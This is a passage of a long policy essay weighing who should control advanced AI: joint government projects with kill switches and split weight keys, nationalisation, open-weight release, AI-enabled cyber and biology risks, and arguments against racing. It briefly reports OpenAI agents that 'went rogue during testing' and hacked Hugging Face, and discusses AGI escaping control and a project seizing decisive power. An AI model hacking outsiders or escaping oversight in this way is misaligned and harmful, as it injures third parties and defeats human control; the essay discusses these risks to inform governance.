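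Some supporters of centralising AI development think it will happen anyway and that governments should therefore start early and do it well. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but Davidson and Hadshar note that a second firm can still make money if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. Governments can also get what they need for defence by contracting with private firms, as they already do for other military technology.

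### Whether slower would be better

John Wentworth, another reader, thought the note had missed the most important consideration, which was that centralising would probably slow progress enormously. His example was nuclear fusion. Many groups worked on it in the 1960s and learned quickly, but then funding went to a few very large machines and progress became very slow. Another reader replied that fusion had been waiting for better magnets and electronics, so centralisation was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. Wentworth dismissed the Manhattan Project as a counterexample because almost nobody in the West had been working on the bomb before it began.

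Davidson and Hadshar had already mentioned bureaucracy, but only as a reason why centralising might not lengthen the lead over China. Wentworth's point can be a reason to centralise, because slower progress leaves more time to solve alignment. One of the two authors accepted this as reasonable but didn't agree, because they thought bureaucracy would make the project less competent in general, including at safety work.

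The delay would be less useful if Chinese developers carried on at the same speed, because a slow American project would lose its lead, and with it the chance to pause later. Supporters therefore can't promise both that pooled compute will get America further ahead and that bureaucracy will give everyone more time. People who mainly want the delay could also ask for limits on all developers, which would slow AI down without creating the most powerful organisation in the world.

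### A project owned by several governments

Several governments could share a project so that none of them controlled it alone. Forethought published a series on this idea in January 2026. In Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar explain why it might matter so much who owns the project. Somebody has to decide what AGI should do when its written rules are unclear or need changing, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion then turned AGI into superintelligence before anyone could catch up, the board would have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to get its way against all opposition and keep doing so.

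The first organization to develop superintelligence might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. Whether to give that power back would be up to its board, which would in practice be a world government that nobody had voted for.

MacAskill and Hadshar call this speculative. It requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts a long time and stays inside one project. They think a private company is the least likely to achieve this, because its government has an army and could take the company over. They expect a government to do that if a company comes close, but in a hurry and without its allies. So they would prefer governments to plan a joint project beforehand.

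*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) uses a simple model to argue for putting several governments in charge. If each democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, the risk is 20% with one leader in charge, but only 0.16% (0.2⁴) if four leaders would all have to cooperate. The real risk would be higher because the same political movements often win in several countries at once. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader, pointed out that people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. The model also assumes that no leader can act alone, which depends on the project's rules.

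MacAskill borrows most of those rules from Intelsat, the jointly owned venture that built the first global satellite communications network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how member states put in capital, paid to use the satellites and received a return on their investment. The United States could have built the network alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich ones. The members signed an interim agreement in 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law, and the network covered the world by 1969.

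Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the arrangement as follows:

| | Intelsat in 1964 | MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" |
|---|---|---|
| US share of votes | 60.1%, with a floor of 50.5% | 52% |
| Major decisions | The US plus 12.5% of votes | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founding members |
| Technical work | Outside companies under contract | One or more AI companies under contract |
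| End of interim terms | New agreement took effect in 1973 | Within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |

The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would stop training frontier models outside the project unless it gave permission. The United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but would need the support of five other founders for major ones, such as which goals to train into the AI and when to release it. The model with four leaders is therefore a fair guide only to the major decisions.

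Each country's voting weight would be fixed because AGI might allow populations to grow very quickly, perhaps by creating digital citizens. Under one person, one vote, a country could then gain control by adding citizens. With one vote per country, a person in a small state would have far more influence than an American. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that fixed weights could become badly out of proportion over time.

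Enforcing the treaty also counts as a major decision in MacAskill's draft, so the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any attempt to enforce it against itself. The physical safeguards therefore matter more than the votes. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders.

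These are much stronger checks than anything in Amodei's coalition, but they have gaps. Someone has to decrypt a model to run it, so splitting the key protects stored copies better than a model already running in an American data centre. MacAskill also suspects that the US government wouldn't accept kill switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those, which would leave America's chips running.

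The time limit has a similar weakness. The United States gave up its majority in Intelsat, accepting a cap of 40% from 1973, but everyone had expected its technical lead to shrink. Forethought concedes that the United States may be less willing to do the same with AI if its lead is growing. If the first project did become a world government, its strongest member might be renegotiating with countries that could not refuse its terms.

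Countries left out might steal the model, rush to build their own or even attack the data centres. To discourage this, MacAskill proposes that any country that agreed not to train frontier models without permission would receive a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The project would cut off everyone else from AI-related trade. China could join as an ordinary member, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely, even though Taiwan makes most of the chips.

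The money and access could be worth a lot, but the promise about sovereignty is weaker, because outsiders would give up their best means of defending themselves in return and only the founders would have kill switches.

MacAskill himself has become less sure that an international project is desirable. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he writes that improvements in software alone may produce a smaller intelligence explosion than he had thought, and that ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment. He also admits that the plan under-represents most of the world's people. According to *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue most of this research.

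### Nationalisation in American politics

Early in 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against the company. The law, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president direct private industry for national security. The national security journalist Spencer Ackerman had proposed using it for a different purpose.

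Ackerman set out the plan in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars in late 2025. AI executives say their industry is essential to national security. If so, he argued, the industry is too important to leave to a few billionaires, and only the state is strong enough to take it from them. He expected an AI crash, after which the companies would ask for a bailout. The government could then use the Act to set prices just short of confiscatory, or put the companies into receivership.

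Ackerman knew that the law might not allow outright nationalisation. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel industry, and a year later Congress let the government's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act lapse. Ackerman suggested restoring that power, and either relying on judges' reluctance to interfere in national security or appointing more sympathetic judges.

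In the autumn of 2026, Ackerman returned to the subject in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic. The bill would let regulators block models capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing $1 billion in damage. Ackerman unfairly reads this as permission to do any lesser harm, but a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller harms legal. His main complaint is that a handful of people he considers untrustworthy control what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. After some readers mistook the plan for a bailout, Ackerman insisted in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, so confiscation would be even harder to do legally than the original plan.

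Ackerman makes the favoured-group argument with the public as the favoured group and the companies' owners as the rival, so the case doesn't depend on any claim about China.

Adam Thierer makes the opposite case in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. He rejects both because they assume that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Firms discover what works through trial and error, he argues, but if the government part-owned the industry, officials would have to choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He also thinks state control would threaten free speech. To address people's concerns about AI, he prefers broad-based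 taxes and regulations that apply to everyone.

In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) also prefers the state as a referee. He was responding to the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, who had argued in May for nationalising parts of the industry.

Thierer has a good argument against the government running AI as an ordinary industry, where slower innovation is a drawback. His argument is weaker against people who want a single project because they think AI is advancing too fast to control, since some loss of innovation is part of what they want. They would find it harder to dismiss his point about officials choosing favourites, because a single project would have to make nearly all of the country's technical bets.

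### Who would command a public project

Ackerman wants to use the "sprawling growth of presidential authority" against the owners of AI. But the Defense Production Act gives its powers to the president, so using it would move control from several companies to one office. The public would own the industry in name, but the president would decide what it built and for whom. Hegseth's threat shows how easily an administration could use the same law to remove a company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The next president would also inherit any powers Ackerman's allies created.

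Readers of Forethought's work raised the same worry. One accepted that democratic institutions work to some extent, but pointed out that they were untested in a situation where elected officials might be able to seize so much power so quickly. Another, commenting on Davidson and Hadshar's note after the 2024 election, opposed an American project in the near future only because of who would appoint its head. MacAskill and Hadshar mention in a footnote that governments face fewer checks than companies do. A company has to obey courts and regulators that it doesn't appoint, and its customers and staff can leave for a rival. A single national project would remove the rivals and put the regulator and the developer under the same president.

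Government shareholdings change less than the word "nationalisation" suggests, because a government can also command a company it doesn't own. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of each large AI company, which could give it real power over their boards, though it could still leave the managers alone. OpenAI has reportedly proposed a stake of only 5%, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March 2026 valuation, which would bring in public income but few votes. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) describes such a deal as President Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. If that is right, his influence comes from the threat and would be much the same without the shares.

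Public ownership therefore only transfers concentrated control to the government unless the law also divides that control. Intelsat offers a modest precedent. Congress created a company, COMSAT, to manage the system. Six of its 15 directors represented the telecommunications carriers, six represented the general public, and the president appointed only three. A similar board could give an AI project some independence from the president. But the president would still command the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, and would have far more reason to interfere with superintelligence than with satellite communications.

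The most promising proposal for dividing control is one that Davidson and Hadshar sketch. A central project would only pre-train models and test their safety. It would then have to share them with at least half a dozen competing companies, which would adapt them and sell access to the public. The government could enforce safety and security in one place, and the project couldn't charge monopoly prices or use its best models for lobbying. But the project would still have each new model to itself during the safety tests. During an intelligence explosion, a few months of exclusive access could make the sharing rules unenforceable.

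## The case for spreading advanced AI widely

A central project that shared its models with half a dozen companies would still leave advanced AI in very few hands. Some people would rather spread it among millions of people. They doubt that any group stays trustworthy without outside checks, so they think it is a mistake to look for the right group to control AI. They often call their aim "democratising" AI, but people use that word for several policies, some of which conflict.

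### What "democratising" AI can mean

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separate the main meanings. Democratising use means making AI easy for many people to use. Democratising development means helping more people and organisations to build AI or adapt it. Democratising governance means giving the public a say in the rules, including the rules about who may use AI and who may build it. (The paper also covers the sharing of profits, which is a question about benefits rather than control.)

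A company can do one of these without the others. If a billion people talk to a chatbot, its use is very democratic, but the owner can still keep the model secret and set every rule. The start-up Stability AI went further in 2022, when it published its image generator Stable Diffusion for anyone to download and modify. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company, objected to "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world". But Stability AI was also unelected, and it decided alone to publish its model, as a company might when keeping one secret.

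Public control of the rules could even reduce access. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs. Few people besides pharmaceutical researchers would gain much from using it themselves, and someone could easily repurpose it to find new poisons. Voters might reasonably prefer to license a few laboratories to run the tool and then make the medicines available to everyone. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance ahead of access, arguing that wide access is good only if the people it affects would choose it.

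It isn't obvious which public should choose, because a model published in one country reaches all the others. Seger and colleagues suggest assemblies of ordinary people, picked by lot, perhaps from the whole world, who hear from experts before they decide. Meta has tried something close to this. But a company can usually ignore an assembly it convenes, so the public gets real control only if a law makes the result binding.

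Models released to a limited group also tend to leak. In early 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA only to academics and others it approved case by case, and about a week later someone posted it online. A company that wants to share its models with researchers may not be able to keep them from everyone else.

### OpenAI's version

In April, Sam Altman's *Our principles* (2026) restated OpenAI's founding promise to spread AI. Altman contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which people hold power "in a decentralized way". He much prefers the second, and wants OpenAI to put "truly general AI" in as many hands as possible. He also wants key decisions about AI to be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone.

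The essay is far more specific about access than about democratic decisions. Altman describes easy-to-use products and data centres around the world, but he doesn't name any vote, assembly or regulator that could overrule OpenAI. He also expects that the company may at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which would mean restricting users to protect society. OpenAI would presumably decide for itself when to do this. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* argues that the principles also serve to defend OpenAI's business decisions.

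In August, Altman told the podcaster David Senra he feared both that AI might escape human control and that a few companies or people might end up controlling it. He thinks the first fear could itself lead people to concentrate power. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in*, quotes him describing people so nervous about the risks that they want to "trade off a lot of liberty for safety", and thinks Altman almost certainly meant Amodei.

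This is a fair warning about the favoured-group argument, because people who are frightened enough of a rival or a runaway machine will accept almost anyone as their protector. But it doesn't show that the danger is small, and Altman doesn't think it is. In September he predicted, in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, that progress on alignment and safety would determine how fast OpenAI moved from then on. If so, OpenAI will hold back its strongest models until its own staff think they are safe, as Anthropic does. The two companies differ less in practice than Altman's remarks about liberty suggest.

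OpenAI also keeps the parameters of its best models private, though Wheatley notes that it released two open-weight models in 2025, while Anthropic has never released one. OpenAI therefore spreads the use of AI much more than its development. Customers can do a great deal with its closed models, but they cannot inspect them or keep using one after OpenAI withdraws it.

Altman said in October that he would rather have a trillion AIs slightly above human level than a single superintelligence, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview. Having many AIs would make the world less dependent on any one system's goals, but it would do little to spread power if one company ran them all. How widely power is spread depends on how many independent people can direct the AIs or switch them off.

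### Plural AI and a research commons

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist, investor and science fiction author, wants to spread AI further than OpenAI does. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship, and thinks that people from such countries tend to fear concentrated power more than dispersed power. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he argues that several competing companies with closed models are already much less dangerous than one laboratory, and that open-weight models reduce the danger further. He would also like developers to check their AIs using AIs from other developers.

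In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, Naam (2026) compares a "singleton", one extremely powerful AI built by the most trustworthy people, with a messy world in which almost everyone has powerful AI. He points out that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century and that plural societies have done the most for their people's freedom and well-being, while the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. So he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is an exception to this pattern.

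Few of the people Naam disagrees with want a singleton. Amodei, for example, wants several companies to compete under government testing. But The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, including one in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI.

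The history is also less one-sided than Naam suggests. Rod Deyo, a reader, replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked him to imagine a world with "a wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons". Free societies have done well by dividing political power, but they have never given every citizen every weapon. The dispute is over whether advanced AI is more like a printing press or a weapon, and history can't settle that because it includes both kinds of technology.

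Unlike most people in this debate, Naam says what would change his mind. He would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of human extinction. That bar is so high that a model that helped a terrorist kill ten million people would not meet it. It is also not clear that waiting for strong evidence of danger makes sense, because a company that wrongly keeps a model closed can publish it later, but nobody can take back an open-weight model.

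Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, proposed a more limited kind of openness in July 2026. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and develop biological weapons, but he objects to a few private companies deciding who may work at the frontier. His example is an Anthropic policy, since reversed, under which the company's product could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. He thinks the main problem was Anthropic's assumption that the decision was its to make, rather than the decision itself.

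Konwinski wants a research commons, in which universities, companies, governments and philanthropists would pool enough money and compute for independent researchers to work with state-of-the-art models. He compares it with the early internet, whose designers kept its protocols open to everyone even though big telecoms and computing companies had strong reasons to close them. The comparison is weakest on cost, because a new frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, while a student could write internet software on an ordinary computer. Konwinski concedes that a well-funded commons could not match the largest laboratories' budgets, but hopes that scarcity will lead its researchers to ideas the laboratories overlook.

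A commons like this would spread knowledge more than power. Its researchers could expose a company's mistakes, but they would not have an equally strong AI to counter the company's. It might also be one of the safer ways to spread AI, because it could vet the people who handle dangerous models. But somebody would have to decide which researchers to trust, so there would still be a problem of choosing a favoured group, on a smaller scale.

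### Technology that favours defence

In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, begins his case about AI with the balance between attack and defence, which he argues shapes politics. When attack is easy, people need a protector, who then has power over them, whereas people in places that are easy to defend, such as the mountains of Switzerland, can stay free without one.

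Buterin therefore wants to speed up technologies that help people defend themselves but are of little use for attacking others. Examples include cleaner indoor air to stop diseases spreading, software that programmers can prove is free of certain flaws, and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. He calls this approach "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. If it worked, a society could let many people hold powerful AI because a malicious holder couldn't do much harm with it.

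The weakness of this plan is that AI may improve faster than anyone can rebuild software or ventilate offices. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin responded by suggesting that if making people legally liable for harm wasn't enough, the world might want the ability to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless several international bodies approved them every week, and each approval would cover all such chips or none. No country could stop its rivals' chips and keep its own running, so the cut would not put any group ahead. The international bodies would still have to agree on when to make it.

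### When many holders are safer than one

People who want to spread AI expect wide access to make it safer. Companies and governments with comparable AI can restrain any one of them that tries to seize power. Defenders get the same tools as attackers, which is Naam's main argument about cybersecurity. Errors will also be found sooner if more researchers can look for them. Konwinski compares AI with medicine and aviation, which became safer because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes.

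Restraint by other holders can prevent a harm that needs everyone's agreement, as in MacAskill and Hadshar's model, where four leaders all have to cooperate. But if any one holder can cause the harm alone, adding holders raises the risk. Suppose that one person in a million would use AI to cause a disaster if they could. If one person picked at random holds the AI, the risk is one in a million. If a million people hold it, the chance that at least one of them would try is about 63%.

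The attempt might fail, and the other 999,999 might be able to stop it. But the example shows why people who mainly fear tyranny and people who mainly fear terrorism reach opposite conclusions about the same policy. Having more holders makes it harder to seize a country, which has so far required thousands of accomplices, but it may also make the release of a pathogen more likely, since that might require only one person.

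Closed models can still cause harm through mistakes. Axios reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents "went rogue during testing" and hacked Hugging Face, a company best known for hosting open-weight models. The agents harmed outsiders even though the public had no access to them. This is a good reason to let independent experts inspect what laboratories do before release. It is weaker support for having more laboratories, since each one would run its own risky tests.

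### Cyberattacks with cheap models

Wide access also helps attackers, and by late 2026 there was evidence of this in cybersecurity. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers were using software that lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. Programmers had written these tools so that organisations could test their own defences. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

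The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to these tools in combination with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (people who sell unauthorised access to models over the internet). It did not say how many attacks used each. The figures therefore can't show how much safer the world would be without open-weight models, because some attackers would buy from a reseller instead. Closed models still have an advantage, because a company can cut off a reseller once it finds one but can't cut off someone who has downloaded an open model's weights.

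The agency also found that none of the weaknesses was new. The agents worked faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly than human attackers, so they could find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. They were also noisy and easy to detect. Ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. This supports Naam to some extent, since the victims' main problem was neglect rather than an unstoppable weapon. But many organisations have neglected their security for decades, and cheap AI makes that neglect much more damaging.

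AI also helps defenders find flaws in their own software. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, thinks AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Horne gave the example of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, whose programmers had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month.

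Martin said that in early November experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered flaws. This is compatible with the NCSC's later warning, because the attacks it described mostly relied on old flaws.

Attackers and defenders may not benefit equally from the same AI. The NCSC's David Chismon expects attackers to gain more, at least in the short term, because autonomous defences are still immature. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. An attacking agent can fail repeatedly before it succeeds, but a defensive agent can cause the harm it was meant to prevent if it shuts down the wrong hospital server.

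The finding that attackers had nothing novel may also soon be out of date. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that on 1 December the NCSC described "a significant step up in cyber capability" after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no deliberately planted flaw. If open-weight models catch up with these two, good practice will have to include patching within hours, which few small organisations can manage today.

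### A trial with novices in biology

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public experiment on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

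Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through almost every procedure. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made success slightly less likely or more than twice as likely.

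The trial is weaker evidence of safety than its headline result suggests. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It still showed that beginners found the work very hard. The models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

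All the models dated from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. The trial also tested beginners, who often can't tell when an AI has made a mistake. A trained biologist, who can spot those mistakes, might gain much more. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain their own materials, so a real attacker would face obstacles they didn't. The results are mildly reassuring about publishing models as strong as those of 2025, but they can't support publishing models as strong as those of late 2026.

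### Cheap defence and cheap attack

Wide access to advanced AI may eventually help people defend software. Software owners and attackers can use the same search to find a flaw, but once someone has written a fix, they can copy it to every machine with almost no extra work. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman says people will find many more serious flaws than they expect, but that AI also makes it practical to redesign routers, operating systems and applications from scratch. If he is right, attackers will have fewer easy targets.

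The danger is greatest after someone discovers a flaw and before users install the fix. Defenders benefit if they get a strong model first, as they did through Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by months, which gives everyone some time to prepare. But a head start doesn't help a clinic that has an old router and nobody to update it.

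Defense is much harder in biology. A pathogen copies itself, while a vaccine needs trials, factories and millions of people willing to take it. Giving everyone the same AI doesn't change that, because even a doctor with an excellent model needs vaccines to be physically made and delivered. People have been fairly safe so far partly because making a pathogen takes skill and equipment, and AI might supply the skill.

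The most useful defences are those that work against any pathogen, such as filtered air and good masks. In OpenAI's principles, Altman calls for "pathogen-agnostic countermeasures" of this kind, and separately for developers to use AI quickly to secure important software. Buterin would agree with both proposals. But fitting air filters in the world's buildings would take many years, far longer than the afternoon it takes to publish a model, so in biology the defences need to come first.

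A developer that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model to help programmers fix their software also has to accept whatever the model can do in biology. A company that runs its own models can try to spread AI for programming while restricting it for biology, by refusing certain requests and watching for people who try to get around the refusals. With an open-weight model, users can train the refusals away. The developer could leave dangerous biology out of the training data, but a determined user with the right data could teach it to the model later.

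## The case against racing for control

Supporters of a democratic coalition, a public project or wide access disagree about who should control advanced AI, but most expect somebody to build it soon. Opponents of racing think the rush to build it first is the main danger and could do more damage than a rival would have.

### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark, whose research group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, set out this view in *The Hopium Wars*, his October 2024 reply to Amodei's entente strategy. His argument has four steps:

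1. If the West races to build AGI, China will almost certainly race too.
2. Both sides will then cut corners on safety.
3. Researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.
4. Whoever finishes first will therefore probably lose control of it, and a system that nobody controls is no use to either side.

Tegmark calls the race for AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one builds it, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser.

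The argument depends mostly on step 3. Tegmark's evidence in 2024 was that nobody had published a workable plan for controlling such a system, and he challenged readers to produce one. He didn't believe companies were keeping good plans secret, since a company that lost the race would still prefer a competitor's AI under control to machines running the world. Two years later Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reached a similar but milder judgement. It told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in a letter that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI said it was highly uncertain, and the lack of evidence doesn't show that the techniques will fail,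 but it is a poor basis for hurrying.

Step 1 is weaker. Tegmark is surely right that an American sprint would alarm Beijing, but China has its own reasons to want advanced AI. If China would move as fast as it could anyway, American restraint wouldn't slow it down. His argument works best if China's pace depends on America's, and the essay offers little evidence about whether it does.

Step 2 doesn't require anyone to be reckless. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) borrows a simple picture from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are safe as long as their most capable AI stays within the range they know how to handle. Safety research extends that range, partly with help from the AI systems available at the time. If racing doubles the speed of progress, a stronger generation of AI replaces each one in half the time, so researchers know less about safety when they reach the next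 level of capability than they would at a slower pace. A company could put more staff and chips into safety to make up for this, but in a race it would have to take them from the work that keeps it ahead.

Tegmark wants countries to keep developing "tool AI" instead of racing. He defines tool AI as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals, such as finding medicines or driving cars. Each government would set safety standards for its own companies, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Companies would have to show quantitatively that their AI is safe. Tegmark's example is jet engines, whose makers have to show a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Nobody can give such a figure for AGI, so it would stay off the market until somebody could. If an AI might escape control, the standards would cover its development as well as its release.

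The plan is clever because it doesn't start with a treaty. If an uncontrolled AGI would ruin China too, the Chinese government should want to stop its own companies from building one. But both governments would have to believe this. A government that thought its engineers could control AGI would see its rival's standards as an opportunity. Tegmark also counts anything people can control as a tool, so regulators would still have to work out how to measure control, which is close to the unsolved problem he started with. And people could use a controllable AI to help build an uncontrollable one.

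Amodei, the essay's main target, has since moved some way towards Tegmark's position. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for AI's capabilities to improve more slowly, so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. In November he said that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and that the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Two weeks is short compared with America's lead over China, which Anthropic puts at several months or more, but the delay is an example of a leading developer slowing part of its own work.

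### People who never agreed to the risk

Tegmark asks whether racing is wise. Other critics object that companies have no right to take this gamble on everyone's behalf, even if the odds are good.

The philosopher Émile Torres argues against racing for control in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (September 2026). Torres imagines a fertiliser company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to stop it. Yet nobody stops the AI executives Torres cites, who give comparable odds that AI will kill everyone on Earth. Dario Amodei puts the odds at 25% and Elon Musk at 20%. In 2016 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board, which OpenAI never created. His reason for the plan was that if he were an outsider, he would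 want to know why the people at OpenAI got to decide what happened to him.

Torres thinks voters would probably end AI development if asked, and cites a 2026 Pew survey in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% were more excited than concerned. That doesn't show voters would end it, since people can worry about AI and want governments to regulate it without wanting them to stop it.

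James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, reaches a similar conclusion in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), though his beliefs about the technology are nearly the opposite. He doubts that superintelligence is close, because researchers have been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades since the mid-twentieth century. He also considers talk of extinction a distraction from harms that AI already does, such as constantly monitoring warehouse workers. But he thinks AI companies use their rivals as an excuse to move fast. Each points to a competitor who might be less careful, until "speed becomes safety, and caution becomes recklessness". He takes executives' claims that progress is unstoppable to mean that nobody can stop them.

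O'Sullivan disputes premise 2 of the favoured-group argument, that someone will build advanced AI soon whatever any one group does. O'Sullivan argues that it will arrive soon only if investors, governments and researchers keep choosing to pay for it and work on it. They could choose differently, for example by making developers demonstrate safety before release, or by giving citizens' assemblies real authority over contentious uses. But premise 2 is about one group acting alone, and the fact that they could all change course doesn't show that any one of them could change the outcome alone.

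Delay also harms people who haven't agreed to it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and anyone who slows medical AI is deciding that other patients will wait longer for cures. Delay is easier to correct than racing, because a society that waits too long can speed up again, while one that loses control of its AI may never regain it. But the objection that people haven't consented applies to both, so it can't by itself settle how fast to go.

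The objection about consent applies to governments as well as companies. An elected American government could claim its own voters' consent to a national project, but most of the people exposed to an accident would be foreigners with no vote. China's government couldn't claim even its own citizens' consent in the same way.

### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of the worry about corner-cutting. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing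 a disaster.

The parameter µ limits how much the teams' abilities can differ. When it is low, skimping on safety is a good way to win, but when it is high, skill usually decides the race.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 minus its "enmity". A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

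In one example, two teams have µ and enmity both equal to 1, and neither knows anyone's capability, even its own. Both start at total safety, with a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, which adds 0.01 to its expected payoff. But if it wins, which happens about half the time, there is now a 1% chance of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so each team has a reason to cut safety.

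As the teams keep cutting safety, winning becomes worth less because it is more likely to end in disaster. When both have fallen to a safety level of 0.5, a team would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005 from a further cut, so they stop. The chance of disaster is then 50%. Because both made the same cuts, neither has improved its chance of winning.

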